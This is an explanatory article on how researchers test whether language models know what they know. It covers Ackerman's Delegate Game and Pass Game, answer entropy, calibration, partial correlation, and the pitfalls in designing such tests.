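# Testing whether language models know what they know by correlating their confidence with their choices

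## Background: self-knowledge, confidence and partial correlation

Metacognition means monitoring one's own mental states and using the result to guide behaviour. A student does both when she notices that she can't recall an answer and moves on to the next exam question. Researchers now ask whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do anything similar with their own uncertainty. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) surveyed this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and found mixed results and no settled definition of metacognition in a language model.

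When asked how confident it is, a language model may reply that it is 90% sure without consulting any internal state. Developers train models on a large fraction of everything people have written, including countless descriptions of doubt and half-remembered facts, and then train them further to give replies that people like. A model can therefore describe its own certainty by continuing a familiar pattern of text. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, calls the models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports". In one of his examples, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, could either answer a question or hand it to a simulated teammate. It sometimes justified its choice by comparing the teammate's record with its own, although the prompt had never shown it its own score. It put that score at 22% in one explanation and 64% in another.

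A language model's stated confidence has some value, but according to studies reviewed by Steyvers and Peters (2025) in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, it tends to separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities do. The larger problem is that even accurate stated confidence doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model could arrive at "60% sure" by judging how hard the question looks, as an outside observer would.

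Ackerman tests models by their choices rather than by what they say about themselves. The model first answers a set of questions with no option to decline (the baseline test). It later sees the same questions again and chooses, for each one, whether to answer it or hand it over (the choice phase). If the model's confidence in the baseline test helps predict these choices, beyond what anyone could predict by reading the questions, then information about the model's own state is probably affecting them. Ackerman and others call the use of such information introspection.

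### Animals that decline a trial

Comparative psychologists faced a harder version of this problem decades ago, because their subjects cannot talk. Englund and Beran point out in *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could* that verbal reports would not have settled the matter, since people sometimes make up reasons for what they do. Researchers therefore built tasks that mixed easy and difficult trials, and gave the animal an extra response for declining a trial.

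Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, describe the 1995 experiment that started this work. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and had to make one response if it was at 2,100 Hz and another if it was between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. A third response replaced the trial with an easier one. The dolphin chose this third response most often when the tone was about 14 Hz (an eighth of a semitone) below 2,100 Hz, in the range where its accuracy fell to chance. It also swam fast towards the response paddles on easy trials and wavered on hard ones.

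Similar results followed in other species. *Metacognition in Humans and Animals* (Kornell, 2009) summarised a decade of results showing that animals opt out of difficult trials, avoid tests they would probably fail, and bet more boldly when their memories are accurate. *Animal metacognition* (Smith, Couchman and Beran, 2014) covers experiments on pigeons, rats, monkeys and apes as well as the dolphin. Critics have long replied that an animal might simply learn to avoid the stimuli that bring penalties. Even so, *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their own cognitive processes, though it is still unclear whether capuchin monkeys can.

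Ackerman applied the opt-out idea to language models. His first report, in May 2025, judged a model mainly by whether it scored higher on the questions it chose to answer than on the whole set. A fuller paper that September used partial correlation as its main measure and later appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. In the Delegate Game, his version of the choice phase, the model tries to maximise a team's score by answering or delegating each question, and sounding confident does not raise that score.

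A model's delegation choices in the Delegate Game test only whether it knows *that* it knows an answer. Ackerman built a separate Second Chance Game to test whether a model knows *which* answer it would give. In this game, the model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and must answer again without seeing that answer. A model that can tell what it would have said can avoid repeating it. He compares the gap between the two abilities to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, when a person is sure of knowing the word but can't produce it. Models that did well at one game often did not do well at the other, which suggests that the two abilities are separate skills.

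### Token probabilities and answer entropy

To correlate a model's choices with its confidence, an experimenter needs to measure the confidence as a number. A natural candidate is the probabilities that a language model computes as it writes. The model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

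Suppose a model is asked "Which planet has the shortest day?" with the options (A) Earth, (B) Jupiter, (C) Mars and (D) Saturn, and is told to reply with one letter. The experimenter reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the start of the reply, and rescales them if necessary so that they add up to one. The model might assign 0.70 to Jupiter (the correct answer), 0.25 to Saturn, 0.03 to Mars and 0.02 to Earth.

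If a model has to write its answer out in words, it divides its probability among different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Lettered options avoid this because each answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022), the Anthropic paper that began this research on language models, used the same format.

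Answer entropy condenses the four probabilities into one figure for how evenly the model spreads them:

$$H = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$, and an option with zero probability contributes nothing. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. (Some researchers use natural logarithms, which multiply every value by the same constant and leave correlations unchanged.)

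| State of the model | A | B | C | D | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The example above | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Torn between two options | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Evenly split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |

Low entropy does not mean a correct answer. A model that puts 0.97 on Saturn has an entropy close to zero and is wrong.

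### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are two aspects of how well a model's confidence matches its correctness. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence are correct. It discriminates well if it gives right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

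Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) stress in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that a model can be well calibrated without having a high AUC, and vice versa. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5 because its confidence never distinguishes one question from another. A model that gets half its answers right, with 99% confidence on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, has an AUC of 1 but is wildly overconfident. Real models fall in between. Steyvers and Peters give the example of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which had an AUC of 0.778 on multiple-choice questions and was also overconfident.

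Calibration is also easier to repair than discrimination. An experimenter can use a formula to shift the confidence scores without changing their order. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), such a correction greatly improved calibration and, because it preserved the order, did not change discrimination. Discrimination matters more for a test based on choices, because an overconfident model can still delegate the right questions if its confidence is lower on those than on the rest.

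Kadavath and colleagues studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When the answer options were labeled with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. Most of the models were trained only to predict text. Versions trained further on human preferences seemed very poorly calibrated, but dividing their scores by 2.5 before the softmax step largely fixed this.

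That kind of further training is now standard, and it can leave entropy near zero on almost every question, with too little variation to predict much. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Many of the tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, though the Mistral models did not. Results for models that reason at length before answering differed by developer. gpt-oss and Magistral also concentrated their probability on one letter, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out.

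Kadavath and colleagues also faced the problem that partial correlation is meant to address. They trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The 52-billion-parameter model did this well on trivia questions it had not seen in training (AUC 0.864), but it might only have learned which questions are hard in general. To check, the researchers compared two models of equal size with different training data on the questions that only one of them could answer. On the questions only model A got right, A's average predicted chance of being right was 0.463 and model B's was 0.409. On those only B got right, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. Each model had some information specific to itself, but the gaps are only five to seven percentage points, so general difficulty could account for much of the original success.

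### Confounding and partial correlation

A correlation measures the strength and direction of the linear relationship between two quantities. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship. If a model tends to delegate the questions on which its baseline entropy was high, entropy and delegation correlate positively, but this alone does not show that the model used its uncertainty to decide.

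A third factor may affect both the model's entropy and its choice to delegate, which statisticians call confounding. For example, a question full of formulas may raise entropy because it is harder for the model. The same formulas may also lead the model to delegate because, in human writing, people tend to avoid questions that look like that. Entropy and delegation will then be correlated even if neither affects the other.

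A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 questions contain formulas and 50 are in plain prose, and a model is uncertain on 40 of the formula questions and 10 of the plain ones. Suppose it also delegates 80% of the formula questions and 20% of the plain ones, regardless of whether it is uncertain. It then delegates 34 of the 50 questions it is uncertain about and 16 of the 50 it is sure of. This gives a correlation of 0.36 between uncertainty and delegation.

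Comparing questions of the same type exposes this. Among the formula questions, the model delegates 80% of both the uncertain ones and the sure ones, so the correlation within that group is zero. It is also zero among the plain questions. The partial correlation, which removes the part of each quantity that the visible feature can predict, is therefore zero too. A second model might delegate just as many questions of each type but choose them by its own uncertainty. It delegates 38 of the 40 uncertain formula questions and 2 of the 10 sure ones, then 8 of the 10 uncertain plain questions and 2 of the 40 sure ones. Its raw correlation is 0.84, and its partial correlation is 0.75.

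Real questions differ in many visible features, such as topic, length and human-rated difficulty, so grouping questions that match on all of them soon leaves too few in each group. Partial correlation avoids this problem. The analyst uses all the visible features to predict the model's entropy on each question, does the same for its choices, and then correlates the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. This removes only the linear effects of the features the analyst measured.

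### From internal signal to choice

Ackerman's test depends on a signal inside the model that varies with how sure the model is. The signal has to be stronger on questions the model gets right than on those it gets wrong, and it has to affect the decision to answer or delegate.

Nobody observes the signal directly in this kind of test. Even the token probabilities are a stand-in, because the model's last layer produces them and the model has no direct access to them while it is deciding. Ackerman supposes that the model does have access to some earlier state closely related to those probabilities.

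His two main measures depend on the chain in different ways. The correctness-based coefficient is the partial correlation between being right in the baseline test and choosing to answer, and it needs all three links to hold. In his models the middle link was often weak, with the AUC of the baseline token probabilities between 0.5 and 0.75. A model could consistently act on its signal and still get a low coefficient because the signal predicted correctness poorly. The entropy-based coefficient is the partial correlation between baseline entropy and choosing to delegate. It doesn't use correctness, but it requires that entropy accurately reflect the signal and that the experimenter can see the model's token probabilities.

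In the baseline test, a model assigns Saturn a probability of 0.97 on the planet question. If it later chooses to answer that question itself, it has acted in line with its confidence. That choice tends to raise the entropy-based coefficient and lower the correctness-based one.

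## Designing the task: a baseline test, then a choice

To compute either coefficient, an experimenter needs to know how the model did on each question when it had to answer, and whether it chose to answer when it could decline. Ackerman's Delegate Game collects both as follows.

1. The model answers every question in a set, with no option to decline. The experimenter records each answer, whether it was right and, for models that return them, the token probabilities.
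2. The experimenter puts 50 of these questions into a prompt as the record of an earlier round. For each one, the model sees its own baseline answer, unmarked, and whether its teammate got the question right. It does not see the teammate's answer.
3. The model then sees a question that is not among the 50. It replies either with an answer or with the letter T, which hands the question to the teammate. The experimenter repeats this step with further questions.

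The model is told to maximise the number of questions the team gets right. Its teammate is simulated, so Ackerman chooses how accurate the teammate should be and makes up a record to match.

Suppose the model has a chance $p$ of getting a question right, and the teammate gets a fraction $t$ of all questions right. Answering adds $p$ to the team's expected score and delegating adds $t$, so the model should answer whenever $p > t$. A well-calibrated model that assigns a probability of 0.70 to Jupiter should answer the planet question itself if its teammate is right 40% of the time, and delegate if the teammate is right 80% of the time. The experimenter can therefore check that a model has understood the game by seeing whether it delegates more to a better teammate, as nearly all of Ackerman's models did.

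### What each part of the game is for

The teammate is there mainly to stop the model from choosing based on how hard a question looks. A reader of Ackerman's first report, *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, asked whether the models might only be telling hard questions from easy ones, without any knowledge of their own abilities. Ackerman replied that he had added a teammate, instead of just letting the model pass, because of this worry. The teammate's record gives the model evidence about difficulty beyond what it has learned from human writing, and an example of someone else answering differently, which Ackerman hoped would make it rely less on how a question looks.

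Ackerman chose 50 examples, which he considered enough to judge the teammate by and few enough to fit in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. They allow only a rough judgement, since a record of 20 right out of 50 has a standard error of about seven percentage points. The examples have to be different questions from the ones in the game, or the model could look up its own earlier answer in the prompt. They are also drawn at random, and an unusual draw might affect the choices, but the pattern of results stayed much the same when Ackerman reran the game for some models with different draws.

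Answering and delegating share a single reply. The same reader suggested asking first whether the model wanted to delegate, and only then for an answer. Ackerman had considered this, but he wanted the model to think about what it might answer and not just react to how hard the question looked. (He later ran a version that separates the two, to rule out a mechanical effect of the answer options on the choice.)

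### Why the baseline test is a separate pass

The baseline test doubles the work, but the experimenter needs it because the model gives no answer to the questions it delegates in the game. Without the baseline, the experimenter would not know whether the model would have got those questions right, and so would have nothing to compare with its accuracy on the questions it kept.

Token probabilities from the game have a different problem. When T is one of the possible replies, the model divides its probability among five tokens instead of four. If it puts 0.60 on T, the four answers share the remaining 0.40, so none of them can score higher than that. Measured confidence would then partly reflect the decision to delegate, and the two would correlate in any model. The experimenter can drop T and rescale the other four probabilities, and *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports similar results with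 entropy calculated this way. But those probabilities still come from a prompt in which the model was already deciding whether to delegate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) took the same precaution in their study of abstention, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They measured confidence in a first pass with no abstain option, so that the option could not affect the measure.

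Confidence measured in a separate baseline pass is an imperfect record of the model's confidence when it chooses, because the model sees the same question under two different prompts and may answer it differently. On the questions that Ackerman's models chose to answer in the game, they gave a different answer from their baseline nearly 30% of the time, and the weaker models did so more often. In the study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o still preferred its first-pass choice among the four real options in 82% of later trials.

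Ackerman recorded the choices, and the baseline answers to short-answer questions, at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, because random sampling would add more noise. He used the same questions for the Second Chance Game, so one baseline pass serves both games.

### Four question sets

Ackerman started with two sets of questions. GPQA is a standard benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and he used 447 of them after light filtering. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions on many topics, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", and he drew 500 at random.

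Ackerman's second report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, used the same accuracy measure as the first. Models initially seemed to judge what they could answer much better on GPQA, where eight of 11 improved by more than chance, than on SimpleQA, where only two did. This was surprising because people usually find it easier to tell at a glance whether they know a fact than whether they can solve a problem.

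The two sets differ in both subject and format. GPQA is multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas in SimpleQA it has to produce the answer itself. To separate the effects of subject and format, Ackerman converted each set to the other's format. He removed the options from GPQA to make GPSA, and had Claude Opus 4 write plausible wrong options for the SimpleQA questions to make SimpleMC.

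| | Multiple choice | Short answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific reasoning (447 questions) | GPQA | GPSA |
| Facts (500 questions) | SimpleMC | SimpleQA |

Format mattered more. Several models that had failed on the factual questions succeeded when they were given answer options, and most models did worse on the science questions when the options were removed. But the second report traced much of this to two things other than self-knowledge. Some models delegated far too much or too little, and some changed right answers to wrong ones between the baseline test and the game. Either can cancel a gain in accuracy even if the model's choices follow its confidence. When Ackerman instead correlated each choice with baseline correctness, the differences between the question sets were much smaller. An experimenter who used only GPQA and SimpleQA, and only the accuracy measure, might have concluded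 that language models can't tell which facts they know.

Wrong options affect how hard a question is, so they need to be chosen with some care. Kumaran and colleagues made their own multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, in which every question had one unrelated wrong option. For the award question, that option was "Golden Gate". A model can rule it out without knowing anything about the award, which leaves three options.

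### Grading short answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but a correct short answer can be worded in many ways. Ackerman first checked whether the reply matched the reference answer exactly, after tidying up the text. If it didn't, three other language models judged whether the two meant the same thing. He picked the judges from a pool of four (Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek Chat), leaving out any made by the same company as the model under test. He accepted the judges' consensus and dropped the question if there was none.

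The exact match alone would not have been enough. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) re-examined 72 free-text questions that a program had graded by comparing strings. Of the 168 answers from 20 models that the program had marked wrong, 83 were correct and differed from the key only in notation. For example, it had rejected "(1+√5)/2" where the key was "golden ratio". It had also accepted wrong answers, such as 2.7141 for a key of 2.7183.

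Grading errors like these weaken the correctness-based coefficient, because a model that rightly chooses to answer a question looks as if it has misjudged itself. They don't affect the entropy-based coefficient.

### How hard the questions should be

The questions have to be of moderate difficulty, so that the model gets a fair number right and a fair number wrong. If a model gets 98% of the 447 GPQA questions right, it makes only nine errors, and the correctness-based coefficient depends almost entirely on its choices on those nine. The entropy-based coefficient is also less informative, because a model that finds every question easy has low entropy on all of them.

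In Ackerman's baseline tests, the models' average accuracy ranged from 30% to 75% on multiple choice, with a mean of 48%, and from 9% to 42% on short answers, with a mean of 22.8%. Multiple-choice scores were almost identical on the science and factual questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a difference in self-knowledge between those two sets. In the short-answer format, the factual questions were slightly easier, by 4.3 percentage points.

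Lucky guesses become a problem at the bottom of these ranges. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question still gets it right a quarter of the time. If it guesses correctly in the baseline test and later delegates the question, it has judged itself well but is recorded as delegating a question it could answer. Lucky guesses are rare with short-answer questions, but a model that gets only 9% of them right has just 45 or so correct answers in a set of 500.

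Question sets also go out of date as models improve, because newer models make fewer errors. Cacioli tested 20 models from 2025 and 2026 on 452 two-option questions, and half of the models made fewer than 35 errors. By Cacioli's calculation, an experimenter needs at least 35 errors to establish that a model stands by more than 90% of its wrong answers, and 35 is enough only if the model stands by all of them. If it stands by 95% of them, the experimenter needs 139 errors. The number of questions should therefore depend on the model's likely error rate. A model with 95% accuracy would need about 700 questions to produce 35 errors.

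### Asking for a confidence rating

The Delegate Game takes a lot of work to set up, and two simpler designs could serve a similar purpose. In the simplest, the model sees a question and picks one of eight ranges, from under 5% to over 90%, for its chance of answering correctly. This takes one short prompt per question, gives a graded estimate instead of a yes or no, and doesn't require the model to judge a teammate.

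Ackerman collected such ratings from every model that returns token probabilities, on all four question sets, and compared them with the probability that the same model would answer the question in the Delegate Game. In most cases, surface cues were more strongly related to the ratings than to the game choices after he controlled for baseline entropy, and baseline entropy was more strongly related to the game choices after he controlled for surface cues. The ratings therefore depend more than the game choices do on how hard the question looks, and less on how uncertain the model was when it answered.

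That supports using the game but doesn't show which of its features helps. The rating prompt lacks the game's teammate, score and 50 examples, any of which could account for the difference.

### The Pass Game

Ackerman's other alternative, the Pass Game, keeps the score but removes the teammate. The model can answer a question or pass. It gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is $p$, the expected gain from answering is $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$, so to maximize its expected score, the model should answer whenever $p$ is above 50%.

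The Pass Game's results were broadly similar to those of the Delegate Game, but passing depended more on how hard a question looked. Ackerman had separately asked each model what percentage of college-educated people would get each question right, as an estimate of its apparent difficulty. He then measured, as an AUC, how well this estimate separated the questions a model declined from those it answered. The AUC was 0.07 higher in the Pass Game than in the Delegate Game (P = 0.0046). When he used baseline entropy instead of the difficulty estimate, the AUC was 0.036 lower in the Pass Game, a difference just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (P = 0.0574).

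Both differences are small. The teammate probably makes models rely slightly less on how hard a question looks, but they still rely on it, so any version of the test still needs statistical controls for surface cues.

One advantage of the Pass Game is its much shorter prompt, which matters when an experimenter has to run it hundreds of times for each model. Another is that the threshold for answering is the same for every model and doesn't depend on how well the model has judged a teammate, so the Pass Game is a useful check on the Delegate Game. Ackerman's second report describes models that delegated much more or much less than they should have. The same general pattern appeared in a version with no teammate, so misjudging the teammate probably wasn't the cause.

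An experimenter can also move the threshold by changing the penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give the general rule. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points, the model should answer when its confidence is at least

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

A penalty of one point gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of ten gives 91%. The penalty should suit the questions. On the short-answer sets, where Ackerman's models averaged about 23% accuracy, a well-calibrated model should pass on most questions if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. A penalty of a third of a point would lower the threshold to 25% and probably produce a more even split between answering and passing.

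### Choosing after the answer

Another option is to let the model answer first and then decide whether to stand by its answer. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) asked models after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. This produces both an answer and a choice for every question, so a separate baseline pass is unnecessary.

The drawback of asking a model to keep or withdraw its answer is that it can read the answer it has just given. It may spot a mistake just as another model reading the same text would, without needing access to its own confidence. The choice is therefore a good test of whether a model catches its errors, but a poor one of whether it knows in advance what it can answer.

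One part of Cacioli's battery puts the choice first. The model could answer directly for full credit, ask for a hint for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Declining beats answering directly only if the model's chance of being right is below 25%. The hint gives a moderately unsure model a middle option, which a two-way choice lacks. It also complicates the analysis, because a model might ask for hints out of general caution.

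### Design failures and their symptoms

In his first report, Ackerman tried a version of the game that models could play well without consulting their own confidence. Most models had done badly on SimpleQA, so he reran the game with the model's own answers to the 50 example questions marked as correct or incorrect. The models then chose much better, but some explained their choices and repeatedly cited the marked answers as the reason for delegating. Although the game questions were new, the marked answers could still help with them. For example, if they showed that a model had gotten most of the sports questions wrong, it could delegate the next sports question on that basis.

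Ackerman tested this explanation on Claude Sonnet 3.5. He gave the same marked record to Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked whether the test-taker would probably get each new question right. Gemini had no access to Sonnet's internal state, yet its guesses helped predict which questions Sonnet delegated. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* reports that Sonnet's baseline correctness still predicted its choices after he controlled for these guesses and for surface cues, but that this was not quite true of Grok 3.

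The standard version of the game therefore doesn't mark the model's answers right or wrong. The model may still learn a little about its accuracy by looking over its old answers and noticing that some are wrong. An experimenter who suspects this can repeat the Gemini check.

Models sometimes refused to answer a short-answer question in the baseline test, usually saying that they did not know. Ackerman excluded these questions because they had no answer to grade, and he did not count the refusals as evidence of introspection. The exclusion is reasonable, but it probably removes some of the questions the model was least sure about, which it would have had most reason to delegate. Experimenters should at least report how many questions they excluded.

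Counting refusals as wrong answers is worse. In the first version of Cacioli's analysis, DeepSeek-R1 declined 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The software recorded each refusal as an answer that the model kept and bet on, and the grader marked it wrong. R1 therefore appeared most confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.80 between confidence and correctness. Cacioli later withdrew the result as an artefact of the scoring.

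The choice phase can also fail if the model nearly always makes the same choice, because a correlation needs variation in both quantities. Kumaran and colleagues dropped Llama 3.1 70B from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Suppose a model gets half of 1,000 questions wrong and abstains on 40, all of them questions it got wrong. The correlation between being wrong and abstaining is only 0.20, even though every abstention was justified.

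Models often answer almost every question. Wang and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer as high as 100 points, at which a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident. Their models still almost never abstained, even on very hard exam questions, and telling them to use their confidence to decide made little difference. Some of Ackerman's models were very reluctant to delegate even to a teammate with a perfect record. Grok 3 leaned the other way and delegated questions to a teammate that had got only 5 of 50 right. In Cacioli's corrected data, DeepSeek-R1 kept just 24 of its 452 answers, although 446 were correct.

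Rewording the prompt sometimes solves the problem. Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%. They used the paraphrase with the highest abstention rate. Experimenters who reword the prompt should choose the wording by how often the model abstains, before looking at any coefficient, because picking the prompt with the highest coefficient would inflate the result.

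## Choosing a measure of the model's internal confidence

The baseline test must produce one number per question that measures the model's confidence. Several proxies are available, and the choice affects the result because some depend on whether the model was right and others only on how sure it was.

| Confidence proxy | What it requires | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline correctness | An answer key | Has only two values, and treats a confident error as low confidence |
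| Answer entropy or top-token probability | Token probabilities and a fixed list of options | Hardly varies in many reasoning models |
| Answer frequencies | Many samples per question | Noisy unless there are many samples |
| Stated confidence | One extra prompt per question | Depends heavily on how hard the question looks |
| Classifier trained on hidden activations | Access to the model's internals, and labelled examples | Often fails on questions unlike those it was trained on |

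### Confident and wrong

Baseline correctness is the only proxy Ackerman could use for every model and every question set. It is coarse because an answer the model barely preferred counts the same as one it was certain of. It also conflates the model's confidence with the truth of its beliefs.

Suppose a model has a teammate who is right 80% of the time. On the planet question, the model gives Jupiter a probability of 0.70, so it delegates. On another question, it gives a wrong option 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, so it answers. Both choices follow its confidence, but they tend to lower the correctness-based coefficient because the model delegated a question it got right in the baseline test and kept one it got wrong. They tend to raise the entropy-based coefficient because the model's entropy was higher on the question it delegated (1.12 bits) than on the one it kept (0.24 bits).

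Confident errors can greatly lower the correlation between being right and answering. Suppose a model is sure of its answers to 60 out of 100 questions and gets 40 of those right. It is unsure of the other 40 and gets 10 of them right. In the game, it answers every question it is sure of and delegates the rest. The correlation between being sure and answering is then 1, but the correlation between being right and answering is only 0.41. The second correlation would have been 0.80 if the model had been right on all 60 questions it was sure of.

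Models also differ in how many confident errors they make. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy often differ greatly in overconfidence, and that partial or outdated memory of a subject causes much more overconfidence than complete ignorance. Two models with the same baseline accuracy could therefore get different correctness-based coefficients even if they used their confidence equally well.

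The better measure depends on what the experimenter wants to know. Someone deciding whether to trust a model to hand over the questions it would get wrong should use correctness, because they need to worry about confident errors. Entropy is better for testing whether a model uses its own internal state, since a firmly held false belief is still part of that state.

Top-token probability, the probability of the model's preferred option, is closely related to entropy, but the two can differ. A model that splits its probability evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit. If it puts 0.50 on one option and divides the rest evenly among the other three, its entropy is 1.79 bits. Its top-token probability is 0.50 in both cases, and a well-calibrated model should make the same choice in both because its chance of being right is the same. Top-token probability is therefore closer to what a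 model needs to play the game well, while entropy reflects the whole distribution. Ackerman used entropy for his coefficient and top-token probability to measure discrimination and answering bias. Both can be computed from the same option probabilities.

### What models can learn about their own accuracy

Another way to choose between correctness and entropy is to ask which one a model can detect in itself. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download). They trained each model to predict, before answering a question, how much probability it would assign to the correct option. The multiple-choice questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning first. The researchers tested each model on categories of question left out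 of its training.

Before training, the researchers asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These estimates barely correlated with accuracy, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the untrained models wrote their estimates as text, while the researchers read the trained models' estimates from a probe, a simple linear layer attached to the end of the network.

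The more important result concerns what the models had learned. Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and also with what they call output consistency:

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the answer entropy and $M$ is the number of options, with both logarithms in the same base. Output consistency is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 0 when it spreads the probability evenly across all options. It does not depend on which option is correct.

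On medical topics that were not in its training data, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). This confidence was often far too high on questions where the model put nearly all its probability on a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the chance level, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero. In arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

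The researchers attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test consisted of easy multiplications, and the training data included easy additions and harder multiplications. The medical test covered subjects such as ophthalmology, which were further from anything in training. Trained confidence also followed consistency when the researchers gave medical and academic questions to the models trained on arithmetic. The further an individual question was from the training data, the closer trained confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. Models also learned to follow consistency early in training, and learned how accurate they were on particular questions only later.

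When a model's choices follow its consistency, Yax and colleagues compare this to first-person knowledge, because the model is using a property of its own current state. When its choices follow its accuracy, they compare this to third-person knowledge, because an outside observer who had seen enough of the model's results could also learn which topics it does badly on.

This favours entropy as the proxy for a test of introspection. A model has no direct access to the truth, and on unfamiliar questions even models trained to predict their accuracy mostly detected how firmly they leaned towards an answer. A high correctness-based coefficient requires more than detecting that lean. Third-person knowledge can also raise the coefficient, since a model that has learned it is bad at organic chemistry can delegate those questions without consulting its state on any of them. Experimenters who use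 correctness therefore have particular reason to control for topic. However, the models were small, and the study shows which signals they can learn to use. A model without that training may use different ones when it delegates.

Entropy is only a stand-in for some earlier state inside the model. To look for such a state, Yax and colleagues also repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The correlation between trained confidence and accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, and in arithmetic, confidence now followed accuracy only slightly more closely than consistency. On the medical and academic questions, however, it still followed consistency more closely than accuracy, by about the same margin as before. Information about how concentrated the answer will be can therefore exist well before the network computes its output probabilities, although the training may have helped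 to put it there. Ackerman's test relies on this kind of upstream correlate, and experiments that directly alter a model's confidence suggest that the output probabilities reflect only part of it.

A model's vocabulary may contain several tokens for the same letter, for example "A" with and without a space before it. Yax and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the tokens for each letter, and anyone who reads token probabilities should do the same.

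### Models that do not return token probabilities

Seven of the models that Ackerman tested, including GPT-5 and all the Claude models, did not return token probabilities. For three smaller Claude models, he asked each multiple-choice question repeatedly at temperature 1, recorded the most common answer as the baseline answer, and used the frequencies of the answers as probabilities. At temperature 1, a model samples each option according to the probability it assigns to that option, so the frequencies estimate those probabilities. If the true probability of an option is 0.70, the standard error of the estimate is about 14 percentage points with ten samples and 6 with 50. For the four larger models, he took a single answer at temperature 0, so the only indicator of their internal confidence is whether that answer was correct.

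A method that takes less compute uses two prompts. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) asked small models each question once with the normal options and once with "I don't know" added, and treated a model as uncertain if its answer changed at all. It counted a bad outcome whenever the model gave a wrong answer or the method discarded a right one. The method cut bad outcomes from 40% of questions to 29%, compared with 37% for a cut-off based on token entropy. The models seldom chose "I don't know", and most of the gain came from questions where they switched to another ordinary option. The method also still worked after two of the models were trained further on the task, which made their token entropy much less informative.

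This method has a drawback for a delegation test because the added option lets the model decline, which the baseline test is supposed to prevent. Rewording the question or shuffling the options instead would avoid this. Two prompts also give only a yes-or-no result, so a graded measure would need more variants.

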